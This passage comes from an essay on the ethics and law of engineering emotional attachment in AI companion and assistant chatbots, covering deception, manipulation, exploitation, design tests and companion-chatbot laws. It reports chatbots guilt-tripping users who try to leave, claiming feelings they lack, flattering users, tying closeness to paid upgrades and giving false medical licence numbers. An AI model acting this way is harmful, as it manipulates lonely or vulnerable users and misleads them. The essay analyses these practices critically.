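Sparrow thinks we have a weak duty to ourselves to see the world as it is, and that someone who finds happiness with a robot dog is foolish rather than immoral. He blames the designers, who encourage the mistake. He imagines connecting lonely grandparents to a virtual world of parties and skiing trips while they lie in a drab nursing home, and he expects few people to approve, even if the grandparents would rather stay in the simulation.

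But users often know what they are talking to, as Weizenbaum's secretary did. Lott and Hasselberger quote a Replika user who has friends and family and says the companion "fills in some too quiet corners" of everyday life. The quotation comes from Replika's website, so the company presumably chose it, but the user doesn't sound confused.

Sparrow anticipated this reply, arguing that anyone who loves a robot as they would love a real dog must be mistaken about it at some level, whatever they say. In *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, Rodogno (2016) challenges this kind of criticism by drawing on work about emotional responses to fiction. People cry at a film without believing anyone has died, so a strong feeling need not depend on a false belief. Hornsby, in a thesis on friendship with robots, distinguishes users who believe a robot is their friend, and are therefore deluded, from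 users who only make-believe that it is.

The comparison with fiction is more convincing for an evening's conversation with an AI than for a year's. A film ends, and its characters don't remember details about the viewer's family, as an AI can. In the British experiment by Kirk and colleagues, a month of talking to a warm model made people slightly more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, although they knew they were talking to software. Someone could start by pretending that the AI is conscious and gradually come to believe it without noticing.

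Danaher denies that a caring manner is deceptive just because it comes from a machine. Nobody can look inside another person's mind, he argues, so people judge a partner's love by the partner's behaviour, and they should judge robots the same way. If a robot's affectionate behaviour is varied and consistent enough, its user is entitled to treat the affection as genuine. In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), he argues that robots could even meet the classic ideal of friendship, in which friends share values and make each other better people.

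Behaviour is weaker evidence of feeling in a chatbot than in a partner, though. Developers train language models on human writing and then reward the replies that people like, so a model would learn to write affectionately whether or not it felt anything. Kirk and colleagues could make their model write more or less affectionately by adding a list of numbers. If a woman learned that a stranger could adjust her husband's affection in the same way, she would trust it less. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?* criticises Jecker's related defence for assuming that AI can be caring, which is the point in dispute.

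Some affectionate statements are also false whatever one thinks about machine minds. A typical chatbot does no processing for a user between messages, so if it tells Daniel, the hospital porter, that it missed him all afternoon, that is false.

Danaher is much harder on companies that use a friendly manner to hide something. His example is a robot that turns its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera keeps recording. He recommends asking whose motives a robot's signals serve, and names this question after Cyrano de Bergerac, who wrote another man's love letters. If a companion greets Daniel with "I was hoping you'd write" because the company found that this line brought more people back the next day, the line serves the company's motives.

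Danaher calls such concealment betrayal when it works against the user's interests. A company that sells a product as a friend invites the trust people give to friends, and he argues that it should also accept a friend's duty of loyalty. The company can owe this duty even if the chatbot is not anyone's friend, because the company invited the trust.

*We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2021) argues that robots can create false beliefs without anybody intending it, and that this is wrong when it harms individuals or society. By that standard, a company can be open to criticism even if it never meant to mislead anyone, but a warm tone that does no harm is acceptable. The deception argument is strongest against false claims about a chatbot's own feelings and against affection that conceals a commercial purpose.

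### Manipulation

A design can also be manipulative without telling any lies. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They consider its deepest harm to be the harm to autonomy, a person's control over their own life, so it can wrong people who lose no money by it. Their view supports this argument:

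1. Influence is manipulative if it works through weaknesses that people haven't considered.
2. Companions build attachment through such weaknesses, for example by appealing to people's reluctance to abandon anyone who seems hurt.
3. Manipulation wrongs people by taking away some of their control over their own decisions.
4. So it is wrong to build attachment in this way.

All good design affects feelings in ways people seldom consider. A children's ward has bright murals, and a good nurse lowers her voice before an injection. Both affect how the patient feels without offering an argument. Either these are manipulation, and manipulation is often fine, or we need a criterion that separates them from an AI companion's pleading.

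Susser and colleagues' criterion for manipulation is that the influence is hidden. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, replies that some manipulation is completely open. In an example he borrows from another philosopher, a daughter has booked a trip to New York, and her father, who thinks the city is dangerous, tells her that he and her mother will be "sick with fear". She may see what he is doing and still feel so guilty that she cancels. A companion that says it will be lonely puts the same kind of pressure on its user.

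One could answer that the daughter merely gave in to a bad reason, which she was free to reject. But Klenk points out that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the victim sees through it. Victims who could have noticed it would then seem partly at fault, and governments might teach people to spot manipulation, which is easier than restraining the companies responsible.

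By Klenk's own criterion, carelessness, someone acts manipulatively when they try to get a person to do, think or feel something without caring whether their method shows that person any reasons for it. Suppose Daniel is about to log off from a chatbot at midnight. A reply that mentions his early shift gives him a reason to go to bed, but "You're leaving already?" gives him no reason to stay. A company that wanted only to delay him would use the second reply whether or not staying was good for him.

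Training for engagement can be careless in this sense. Nie and colleagues at Meta used a prediction of whether a user will soon write again. Such a prediction is the same whether the user has something to say or feels too guilty to stop.

Klenk suspects that careless influence is often permissible, as when parents deal with young children. A father who turns bath time into a game teaches his daughter nothing about why she needs a bath, but the bath benefits her and she probably wouldn't object if she understood the trick. So to judge a chatbot's influence, we also need to know who benefits from it and whether the user would accept it.

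### Exploitation

The charge of exploitation is about who becomes attached and who profits:

1. The people most drawn to AI companions are often lonely or distressed.
2. Loneliness and distress make it harder to turn down comfort or to give it up.
3. Companies earn more as a result.
4. It is wrong to profit from another person's weakness.
5. So it is wrong to earn money by engineering attachment in such people.

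The evidence that vulnerable people are more easily drawn in is mixed. The loneliest students wrote the most to Kai, but Kirk and colleagues found no group that was especially susceptible to a chatbot's warmth. The moral premise is also too broad, since it implies that every pharmacist who sells painkillers to people in pain is doing wrong.

Lonely and distressed people may also gain the most from chatbots. *The Digital Mirror* (Cavalera, Frisone et al., 2026) describes a trial with 104 women with anxiety disorders living in conflict zones. Some received daily support from a chatbot called Friend, and others had three hour-long sessions a week with a psychologist. Anxiety fell in both groups, but it fell further among the women who saw a psychologist. Few people in a war zone can get three hours of therapy a week, so withdrawing the chatbot to protect them from attachment could leave many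 with no help.

People can benefit from a deal that exploits them. A driver stranded in a blizzard may gladly pay £2,000 for a tow and be much better off than if nobody had come. The tow-truck owner has still exploited him, and wouldn't have if he had charged the usual price. By the same reasoning, a company that charges lonely people an ordinary subscription for something that helps them does not exploit them. But if a user writes that she has nobody else, and her AI companion tells her an hour later that they could be closer if she bought the premium plan, the company is exploiting her.

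The reply also works only if users really do benefit, and the evidence for that is better for therapy chatbots than for companionship alone.

More broadly, Sparrow thinks much of old people's loneliness comes from how society treats them, and he would rather create more opportunities for them to be with others than invent robots to keep them company. A robot pet also turns a shared responsibility into something each family has to buy.

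An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) responds that robots could improve relationships between people. A mother who relies on her daughter for every errand may find it easier to be her friend once a robot does some of them. That is a good argument for a robot that does the shopping, but not for one that replaces conversation with the daughter.

### Adults' own choices

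Even if companions are bad for some people, it may be paternalistic to keep adults from them, since that would restrict their choices for their own good. The argument is short:

1. Competent adults may decide how to conduct their emotional lives, even unwisely, if they don't harm others.
2. Many adults choose an AI companion knowing what it is.
3. So it is not wrong to offer them one, and it would be wrong to stop them from having it.

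People stay devoted to football clubs that regularly disappoint them, and stay friends with people their families can't stand. The IEET essay distinguishes friendships based on shared values from those based on usefulness or pleasure, such as that between two tennis partners who know little else about each other. People may reasonably want a chatbot's company even if it can offer only pleasure. This is a strong argument against banning AI companions for adults, but it doesn't justify offering them to children.

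The argument is much weaker as a defence of what companies do to keep their users. A customer's freedom to stay in a bar until closing time doesn't entitle the landlord to hide his coat. A rule against hiding coats restricts the landlord and protects the customer's freedom, so it isn't paternalistic.

Another problem is that using a product can change what people want, as daily personal conversations with ChatGPT did in the trial by OpenAI and MIT. If Daniel says after a year that he would rather talk to ChatGPT than to his brother, he means it, but ChatGPT has helped form that preference.

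Plenty of good things also change people's preferences. A woman who finds opera tedious may come to love it after a season of going with a friend, and nobody thinks her new taste is suspect. Gambling changes what people want too, but we are much less willing to take a gambler's preference at face value.

We can often tell such cases apart by considering what the person would say before the attachment formed and after a long break from it. The woman would probably have been glad to hear, before her first performance, that she would come to love opera, and she would still love it after six months without any. If the gambler had been told before his first bet that he would one day lose his wages to a machine, he would have been horrified, and after six months without gambling he may be relieved to have stopped.

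Daniel could resemble either of them. If he would have been pleased a year ago to know he would have a patient listener, and after a month without ChatGPT he still thinks it improved his life, other people should respect his choice. But if he would have been dismayed to hear that he would stop phoning his brother, and during a month without ChatGPT he starts phoning again and is glad of it, what he said he preferred during the year deserves less weight.

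This method isn't conclusive, because people can also misjudge themselves before they start and after they stop. But it gives companies a reason to make breaks easy, since someone who never manages a month away can't find out what they would think after one.

### What therapists owe their patients

Engineering attachment can't be wrong merely because it is deliberate, since good therapists also encourage attachment deliberately. A therapist remembers the name of a patient's dog and notices when the patient has had a bad week. She may do this out of kindness, but she also does it because a patient who trusts her will tell her more and attempt harder things.

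Professional codes limit how therapists may use their bond with patients. The American Psychological Association's code forbids psychologists to exploit their patients. It also requires them to end therapy when a patient clearly no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit from it or is being harmed by it.

Cavalera and colleagues describe human therapy as gradually reducing a patient's dependence on the therapist, who also disagrees at chosen moments so that the patient can see their own view of the world as one among several. They consider chatbots, by contrast, market-driven and too inclined to agree. The comparison is partly between therapy at its best and chatbots at their worst. Some therapists see patients for years without much progress, and some chatbots may lead people towards human care. In a trial with 60 participants that Cavalera and colleagues cite, 93% of those who used a therapy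 chatbot entered care within three months, compared with 70% of the control group.

Private therapists also earn more when patients stay, so the profit motive alone doesn't distinguish them from companies. But a therapist with a waiting list can soon fill an empty hour, so she loses little by telling a patient he is ready to stop. An app can serve any number of subscribers, so no one takes the place of a subscriber who leaves, and the company loses the income. A therapist who keeps patients for the money also risks losing her licence.

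Some of a therapist's duties would also be appropriate for any company whose users form a bond with its product, but others make sense only when someone is receiving treatment.

| Therapist's duty | Company with a therapy chatbot | Company with a companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Not to use the bond for other gain | Applies. The chatbot should not sell things, and confidences should not guide advertising | Applies for the same reasons |
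| To disagree when that would help | Applies, as part of the treatment | Applies in part. The companion need not treat anyone, but should not endorse every grievance |
| To make the patient less dependent | Applies | Applies weakly. The companion should not discourage other relationships |
| To stop when treatment no longer helps | Applies, if the company tracks symptoms | Hard to apply, because there is no treatment to finish |
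| To end the relationship with care | Applies | Applies. Users need warning and a chance to say goodbye |

The duty to stop is the hardest for a company to accept if it earns money from continued use rather than from recoveries, because it loses income each time it complies. A duty to discharge contented users would be absurd for a companion app, since nobody expects a friend to do that. The nearest equivalent is a duty not to obstruct people who want to leave.

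De Freitas reaches a similar conclusion from attachment theory. He would let companies keep features that support a secure bond, such as constant availability and empathic replies. He would have them remove guilt appeals, pretended distress and other features that exploit people's urge to care for others. For any feature, he suggests asking whether it supports the user or makes it harder for them to leave.

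That question is easy to answer for a guilt appeal, but harder for constant availability, which can do both.

### Three tests for a design

The arguments about deception, manipulation, exploitation and choice suggest three tests that a designer could apply to a feature:

- **Endorsement:** would the user accept the design if someone explained how it works and why the company chose it?
- **Goals:** does it help with something that the user wants for their own reasons?
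- **Exit:** is it easy to leave?

The endorsement test rules out designs that work only while users misunderstand them. But someone who is already attached may endorse almost anything, so it matters whom the designer asks. *In the hands of machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) proposed a related test for robots in aged care, in which older people themselves take part in the deliberation. A company could likewise consult people who haven't yet used its product and people who have stopped using it.

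| Design | Endorsement | Goals | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A therapy chatbot that builds trust | Passes | Passes if the patient improves | Uncertain, because leaving may hurt |
| A companion that says it will be lonely | Usually fails | Depends on what the user wants | Fails |
| An assistant that is merely warm | Probably passes | Unclear | Passes at first, less clear after months of use |

The therapy chatbot remembers that Hannah worries about losing her friend Jo, and speaks kindly to her so that she will attempt harder exercises. She would probably be content if its makers told her they made it warm because patients who trust it are more likely to finish the treatment. The design also serves her goal of no longer assuming that everyone is sick of her. But she may be sad when the treatment ends.

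The exit test should count only the obstacles that a product adds, such as a pleading message or a cancellation page that is hard to find. It should not count sadness at leaving, because patients can feel that with good human therapists too. A company could still pass the test by making the bond so strong that it never needed to plead, so a therapy chatbot should also prepare patients like Hannah for the end of therapy, perhaps by spacing out the last sessions so that they can practise managing alone.

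A companion that says it will be lonely would usually fail the endorsement test, because few people would accept keeping them in the app longer as a good reason for the line. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, such appeals also put people off the app.

But suppose a widower nursed his wife for ten years and misses being needed. He chooses a companion because it asks him to look after it, knows that it is software, and enjoys the pretence. The design passes the endorsement test and serves a goal of his own. It still fails the exit test if the companion says it will be lonely whenever he leaves to visit a neighbour.

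The exit test should take priority here. The other two tests rely on Frank's judgement of what is good for him, and he can correct a mistaken judgement only if he can leave. He can keep a needy character in the story he has chosen, but the company should not let the character plead when he tries to leave. The company also should not give the same character to someone who never asked for one.

The tests are least helpful for an assistant that is merely warm, because Daniel's answer depends on how much the company tells him. He would surely accept that ChatGPT is friendly because people prefer friendly replies, but he might hesitate if he also heard that people in the British experiment were sadder to part from warm models.

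It is also unclear whether the warmth serves Daniel's goals. He first came for help with an email. In that experiment, warm models were no more helpful than cold ones and no better for people's general wellbeing. Daniel can close the app whenever he likes, but doing so may become harder once he is in the habit of opening it every night.

A little unnecessary warmth would hardly be wrong if Daniel were the only user, but a company may make the same choice for hundreds of millions of people. Each of the three tests applies to one person's relationship with the product, so a design used at that scale could pass them all for almost everyone and still leave a large number of people worse off. To find out, the company has to follow its users for months.

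## Design choices and laws

A company could choose between two versions of a chatbot by giving them to randomly chosen groups, asking consenting users three months later how lonely they were and whom they had seen, and keeping the version whose users were doing better. Nie and colleagues at Meta already chose between models this way, but they compared engagement over one week.

This would correct preference training's reliance on reactions to single replies, but it needs many users. To detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, the target in the French trial of personal AI conversations, a company would need about 4,400 people in each group, which OpenAI could easily find but the maker of a small companion app could not.

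A model trained directly on users' answers might also learn to influence those answers. If ChatGPT had convinced Daniel that he never much liked his brother, he might report that he wasn't missing anyone. Comparing finished versions of the model makes this less likely than rewarding individual replies. Counts of phone calls and visits would be harder to distort than answers about feelings, but few people would want a chatbot company to collect that information.

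### Warmth and claims of feeling

Making a chatbot less warm is much quicker. The British experiment supports making general-purpose assistants less warm, because a month with a warm model left people sadder to stop and no better off. It doesn't support making them cold, because people who said goodbye to the coldest model were the most likely to feel worse about it afterwards. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, a formal assistant also did much less for loneliness than a caring one. Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, so toning down a very warm companion might make its users more attached.

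Stopping a chatbot from claiming needs and feelings is a narrower change, and companies would probably lose little by making it, since pleading puts people off the app. The chatbot could still tell Daniel that four weekends in a row would wear anyone down, because that is about him rather than the chatbot.

The danger lies in how the chatbot declines affection. If a lonely woman tells her companion she loves it and gets a stock sentence about language models, she may feel rejected just when she has made herself most vulnerable. Reminders that a chatbot is a machine may do milder harm. Shi and colleagues cite Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), who found that AI replies could make people feel heard, but less so when they were labelled as AI. An honest reply could briefly say what the chatbot is and then return to what the woman said.

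### Exits, breaks and memory

Companies can let users leave easily, as the wellness app Flourish did throughout the farewell audit. But a rule requiring a plain farewell every time would be dangerous, because when a goodbye may mean suicide, the chatbot should be free to ask what the person means.

Break reminders interrupt long sessions, so they suit somebody like Allan Brooks, who talked to ChatGPT for much of the day. They do little about a nightly habit. If Daniel talks to ChatGPT for 40 minutes every evening, he spends 243 hours a year without ever reaching the three-hour threshold in some laws. In the French trial, even short daily conversations left people lonelier. A hard time limit would affect more users than a reminder, but it could cut someone off during a panic attack.

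Shi and colleagues want regulators to cap memory between sessions in emotionally supportive conversations, because they think memory builds familiarity and speeds up attachment. The British experiment gives this view limited support, since memory made little difference there. Forgetting also has drawbacks, because a chatbot without memory can't recognise a repeated request for reassurance, or notice that a girl who seems cheerful today wrote about hurting herself last week.

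### Referral to people and changes of model

A chatbot can also encourage users to talk to other people. Shi and colleagues suggest periodically prompting users to share a worry with a friend, a relative or a professional. Software can sometimes lead people to human help, as a therapy chatbot did in one small trial. But OpenAI says ChatGPT repeatedly referred Adam Raine to help, so repeating a referral is not enough on its own. A user may also take a referral as a polite way of ending the conversation. Asking Daniel "Would your brother be up now?" might help him more than a list of helplines, provided his brother is safe to call.

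De Freitas counts abrupt updates among the features that make an attachment less secure. A company that has to change or withdraw a model can give notice, which seems to soften the loss, and run the old and new versions side by side for a while. If the old model is dangerous, the company may reasonably withdraw it at once, even though this is more painful for users.

### What developers say they do

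OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025. That October, it announced plans to add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. That month it also revised its published rules for model behaviour to discourage language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. OpenAI's automated grader rated 97% of an updated GPT-5's replies acceptable in a set of deliberately difficult conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version.

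That is a large improvement by OpenAI's own definition of a good reply. But the test covers replies to people who already show signs of reliance, so it wouldn't catch the kind remark about Daniel's weekends that began his habit, which nobody would call a bad reply.

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. This standard for reliance resembles the endorsement test and has the same weakness with people who are already attached.

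Outside tests have been less flattering. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tested Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude 4 with 368 messages written to resemble those people send to AI companions. All four models encouraged companionship much more often than they set limits, although they differed considerably. These models are now old, so the results are a better guide to what ordinary assistants did in 2025 than to what the newest ones do.

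### Companion chatbot laws

Lawmakers have required some of these measures, mostly for children. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted twelve American states with such laws by September 2026. All twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI, detect signs of suicidal thinking and refer people to help. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine begin in 2027.

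The table compares the main American laws and the EU's ban on manipulation as they stood in December 2026.

| Law | Whom it protects | Main rules | Enforcement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | All users, with extra rules for known minors | AI notice if a reasonable person would be misled, crisis protocol, three-hour break reminders for minors | Lawsuits by injured users | In force since January 2026 |
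| California, SB 1119 ("Adam's Law") | Under-18s | Memory off by default, time limits, no simulated romance or claims of emotion | Public prosecutors, and lawsuits by harmed children | Most duties begin in July 2027 |
| New York, Article 47 | All users | Notice at the start and every three hours, crisis protocol | Attorney general | In force since November 2025 |
| New York, Article 48 | Under-18s and anyone whose age the company hasn't checked | Twelve kinds of banned feature | Attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation | Begins in January 2027 |
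| Illinois, AI therapy law | People seeking therapy | Only licensed professionals may offer therapy, and AI may not conduct it | State regulator, up to $10,000 per violation | In force since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Everyone in the EU | No manipulative or exploitative AI likely to cause significant harm | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Ban in force since February 2025 |

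The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as any system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The state will publish the numbers, but a high figure could mean either that a company detects distress well or that its users are more distressed.

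California's second law, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, applies much more of the research on attachment. For child users, companies must by default turn off memory and push notifications, end continuous sessions after an hour and limit use to two hours a day. They must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from discouraging breaks, encouraging emotional reliance or claiming a special understanding of the child. The chatbot must not ask for purchases to keep the relationship going. Companies may not use what a child confides to target advertising, and they must undergo independent audits.

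Children may briefly have less protection, because the amended text seems to remove SB 243's break reminders for minors in January 2027, six months before the new time limits begin.

New York's older, simpler law requires companies to tell users at the start of an interaction, and every three hours if it continues, that they are not communicating with a human (*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025). Companies must also make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service (*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*).

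New York's new law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, goes furthest in restricting attachment itself. It bans outputs that suggest a chatbot has human emotions, imply a personal relationship with the user, flatter the user or express the chatbot's own opinions (New York State Senate, *S. 9051--B*, 2026). *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that act sad when young users set them aside, so that guilt keeps the users talking, and the farewell audit found replies of this kind.

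Parts of the ban are too broad. If a chatbot tells a 15-year-old that the opening is the best part of her history essay, it has arguably given an opinion and flattered her a little. The Business Council, a New York employers' group, opposed an earlier version in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, arguing that it would cover educational and general-purpose tools that benefit minors. Its members have an interest in lighter rules, but the final definition still covers any generative AI that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses".

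New York's limit on chatbot memory could make children less safe. The law bars a chatbot from using anything about a young user's health, wellbeing or personal life that it learned in an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago. If a girl tells a chatbot on Monday that she has been cutting herself, no exception in the law lets it take this into account on Wednesday. California's law avoids this problem because its definition of memory excludes information needed for a child's safety. New York's attorney general can write regulations under the law, and this problem would be a good one to address first.

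The law will also affect adults, because companies may offer the banned features only to people whose age they have checked, and a user's own declaration doesn't count. Someone who has confided in a companion for two years, partly because it was private, will have to prove their age or may find in January that it responds less warmly and retains less of what they've said. Companies must offer at least one method of checking age that works without government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company, which should help protect privacy. But the law doesn't require them to phase in the changes, so it could cause the sort of loss that Replika's users suffered in 2023.

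### AI therapy laws

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed professionals may use AI for scheduling, notes and similar support, but they may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate with clients therapeutically or detect emotions or mental states. By November 2026, seven states had banned AI therapy chatbots: Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada (Ruder, 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*).

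There is a reasonable case for such bans. A licensed therapist has training, professional duties and a licence to lose, while a chatbot company may have none of these. Evidence for generative therapy chatbots is still limited, and Therabot needed staff supervision. Chatbots also commonly claim false credentials. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 over characters that posed as licensed doctors. Jaxon White then tested five other products, including Replika and Talkie, and all of them gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when prompted (*As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, 2026).

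Illinois law most clearly restricts supervised uses of AI. Its definition of therapeutic communication includes emotional support and empathy in a clinical setting, so a psychologist there cannot give a depressed patient a chatbot to talk to between sessions, even if she reads every conversation. The patient can still talk to ChatGPT on their own. The law exempts public self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, and a general-purpose assistant may fit that exemption, though the text doesn't mention chatbots. A developer could therefore avoid the ban by not using the word "therapy" and by testing its product less.

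People who lose a therapy chatbot may well turn to a general-purpose AI assistant, although nobody seems to have measured how many do. Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban* reports that the therapy app Ash blocked users in Illinois while it waited for clarity about the rules. Some of those users may have found a human therapist, but others had probably chosen an app because they couldn't afford a therapist or were too ashamed to see one, and the ban didn't remove those obstacles.

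A narrower law could ban false credentials and untested claims while allowing supervised products that have done well in trials. *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* (So, 2026) reports that the state's SB 903 would require a licensed professional to validate AI-generated advice. That would protect patients from some bad advice, but if a clinician had to approve every message, the chatbot could no longer answer at three in the morning. Sampling conversations and reviewing flagged ones, as Kai's clinicians do, would preserve more of that availability but miss more errors.

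Regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could be an alternative to state bans. The agency regulates software as a medical device if it is intended to treat a disorder, but mostly leaves low-risk wellness products alone. When its advisers discussed the subject in November 2025, it had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health. Adam's Law lets a chatbot treat children only if the FDA regulates it as a medical device, so the exemption's usefulness depends on what the agency authorises.

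FDA review would make companies show that a treatment works before they sell it. But it is slow and expensive, and a company can avoid it by selling a similar product for stress rather than depression. In June 2025, Woebot closed its app, a scripted chatbot whose every line a clinician could read. Its founder, Alison Darcy, attributed this largely to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. People continued to get emotional support from assistants whose makers had never sought FDA approval.

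### Manipulation and dependence as legal categories

The EU's AI Act bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision, if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities that arise from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. These rules protect both adults and children and apply to any kind of product.

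Harm is difficult to prove. A companion that pleads with users to stay fits the idea of manipulation well, but delaying them by a minute or two is hardly significant harm. Years of dependence might be, but a regulator would have to show that particular techniques caused it, and ordinary warmth is neither deceptive nor clearly manipulative. The list of vulnerabilities doesn't include loneliness, though a lawyer could argue that it is part of someone's social situation.

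In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services that would bar companies from making it a design goal to replace social contact or induce dependence. Companies would also have to watch for signs of dependence and step in, remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, let them leave easily, and have a human take over if a user announced a plan for suicide.

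This addresses the harm that researchers worry about more directly than an American notice every three hours does. But companies can produce dependence without aiming for it, and preference training may do this. To watch for dependence, companies also have to analyse every user's emotional state, and that information would help a company or a government influence those users.

The best-known enforcement so far has used older laws. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer €5 million in 2025 for breaching privacy law. Pennsylvania's suit concerns medical licensing, and the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 relied on consumer protection law, as Levy (2026) notes in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. These laws already apply to general-purpose assistants, but they usually work only after someone has been harmed.

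The new state laws may also face challenges in court. A December 2025 executive order directed the US Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, partly on free speech grounds. The law firm Nelson Mullins points out that the order can't override state law, though an act of Congress could. New York's ban on a chatbot's "personal opinions" looks more vulnerable to a free speech challenge than California's limits on notifications and hours of use.

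### Adults and slow dependence

Shi and colleagues object that SB 243 focuses on companion products, whereas people often begin confiding in assistants they opened for something else. They want the law to clearly cover ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In *Adam's Law* (2026), written for the law firm ZwillGen, Eichen and Leong conclude that the definition shared by California's two laws probably already covers some general-purpose chatbots. New York's newest definition is broader, though Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) found no ruling that applied it to a particular product. Five other states cover any bot that simulates human conversation, according to Tobey and colleagues.

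Age now limits the laws' protection more than the type of product does. If Daniel lived in California, SB 243 wouldn't require ChatGPT to remind him that it is an AI, because he already knows. It would require a crisis protocol, but he isn't in a crisis. As an adult, he would be covered by Adam's Law only if OpenAI chose to give every user a child's protections instead of checking ages.

Extending all the children's rules to adults would be excessive. An adult may want a companion that remembers him, and a two-hour limit would treat him as a child. There is a better case for extending the rules that protect users' freedom to leave, such as bans on guilt-tripping and on purchases to preserve a relationship, because these would hardly affect a contented user.

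Shi and colleagues' second objection is that rules about single conversations miss gradual changes in whom people turn to. They propose that companies warn new users that the chatbot may come to provide emotional support and change whom they prefer to confide in. The chatbot would also notify users when a conversation moved from a task to emotional support. That notice might have let Daniel see what was happening on the night of the email, but it might also have embarrassed him when he was tired and had just admitted that he nearly cried on the bus. A company could test both effects within weeks by showing the notice to a random half of its users. People also get used to notices, and the researchers expect the notices to raise awareness rather than remove the risk.

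They also propose separating emotional conversations from engagement metrics, so that companies couldn't reward a model for making them longer or more frequent. This acts on the cause, and users would never see it. It would be hard to enforce, because a regulator would need access to training data and a workable definition of an emotional conversation. Daniel's conversation, for example, would be hard to classify because his email was about a rota. A company could also train on user approval instead of engagement, and the resulting chatbot could flatter people without being rewarded for keeping them.

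Their last proposal is independent audits of whether heavy emotional use goes along with rising loneliness or less contact with other people. Adam's Law created child-safety audits, but it keeps the reports confidential, and the attorney general will publish only an annual summary from 2028. Published audits of adults' use would give researchers data that only the companies hold now. They could also mislead, because a link between heavy use and loneliness doesn't show which caused the other. Audits would reveal more if regulators could require companies to run randomised comparisons and publish the results.
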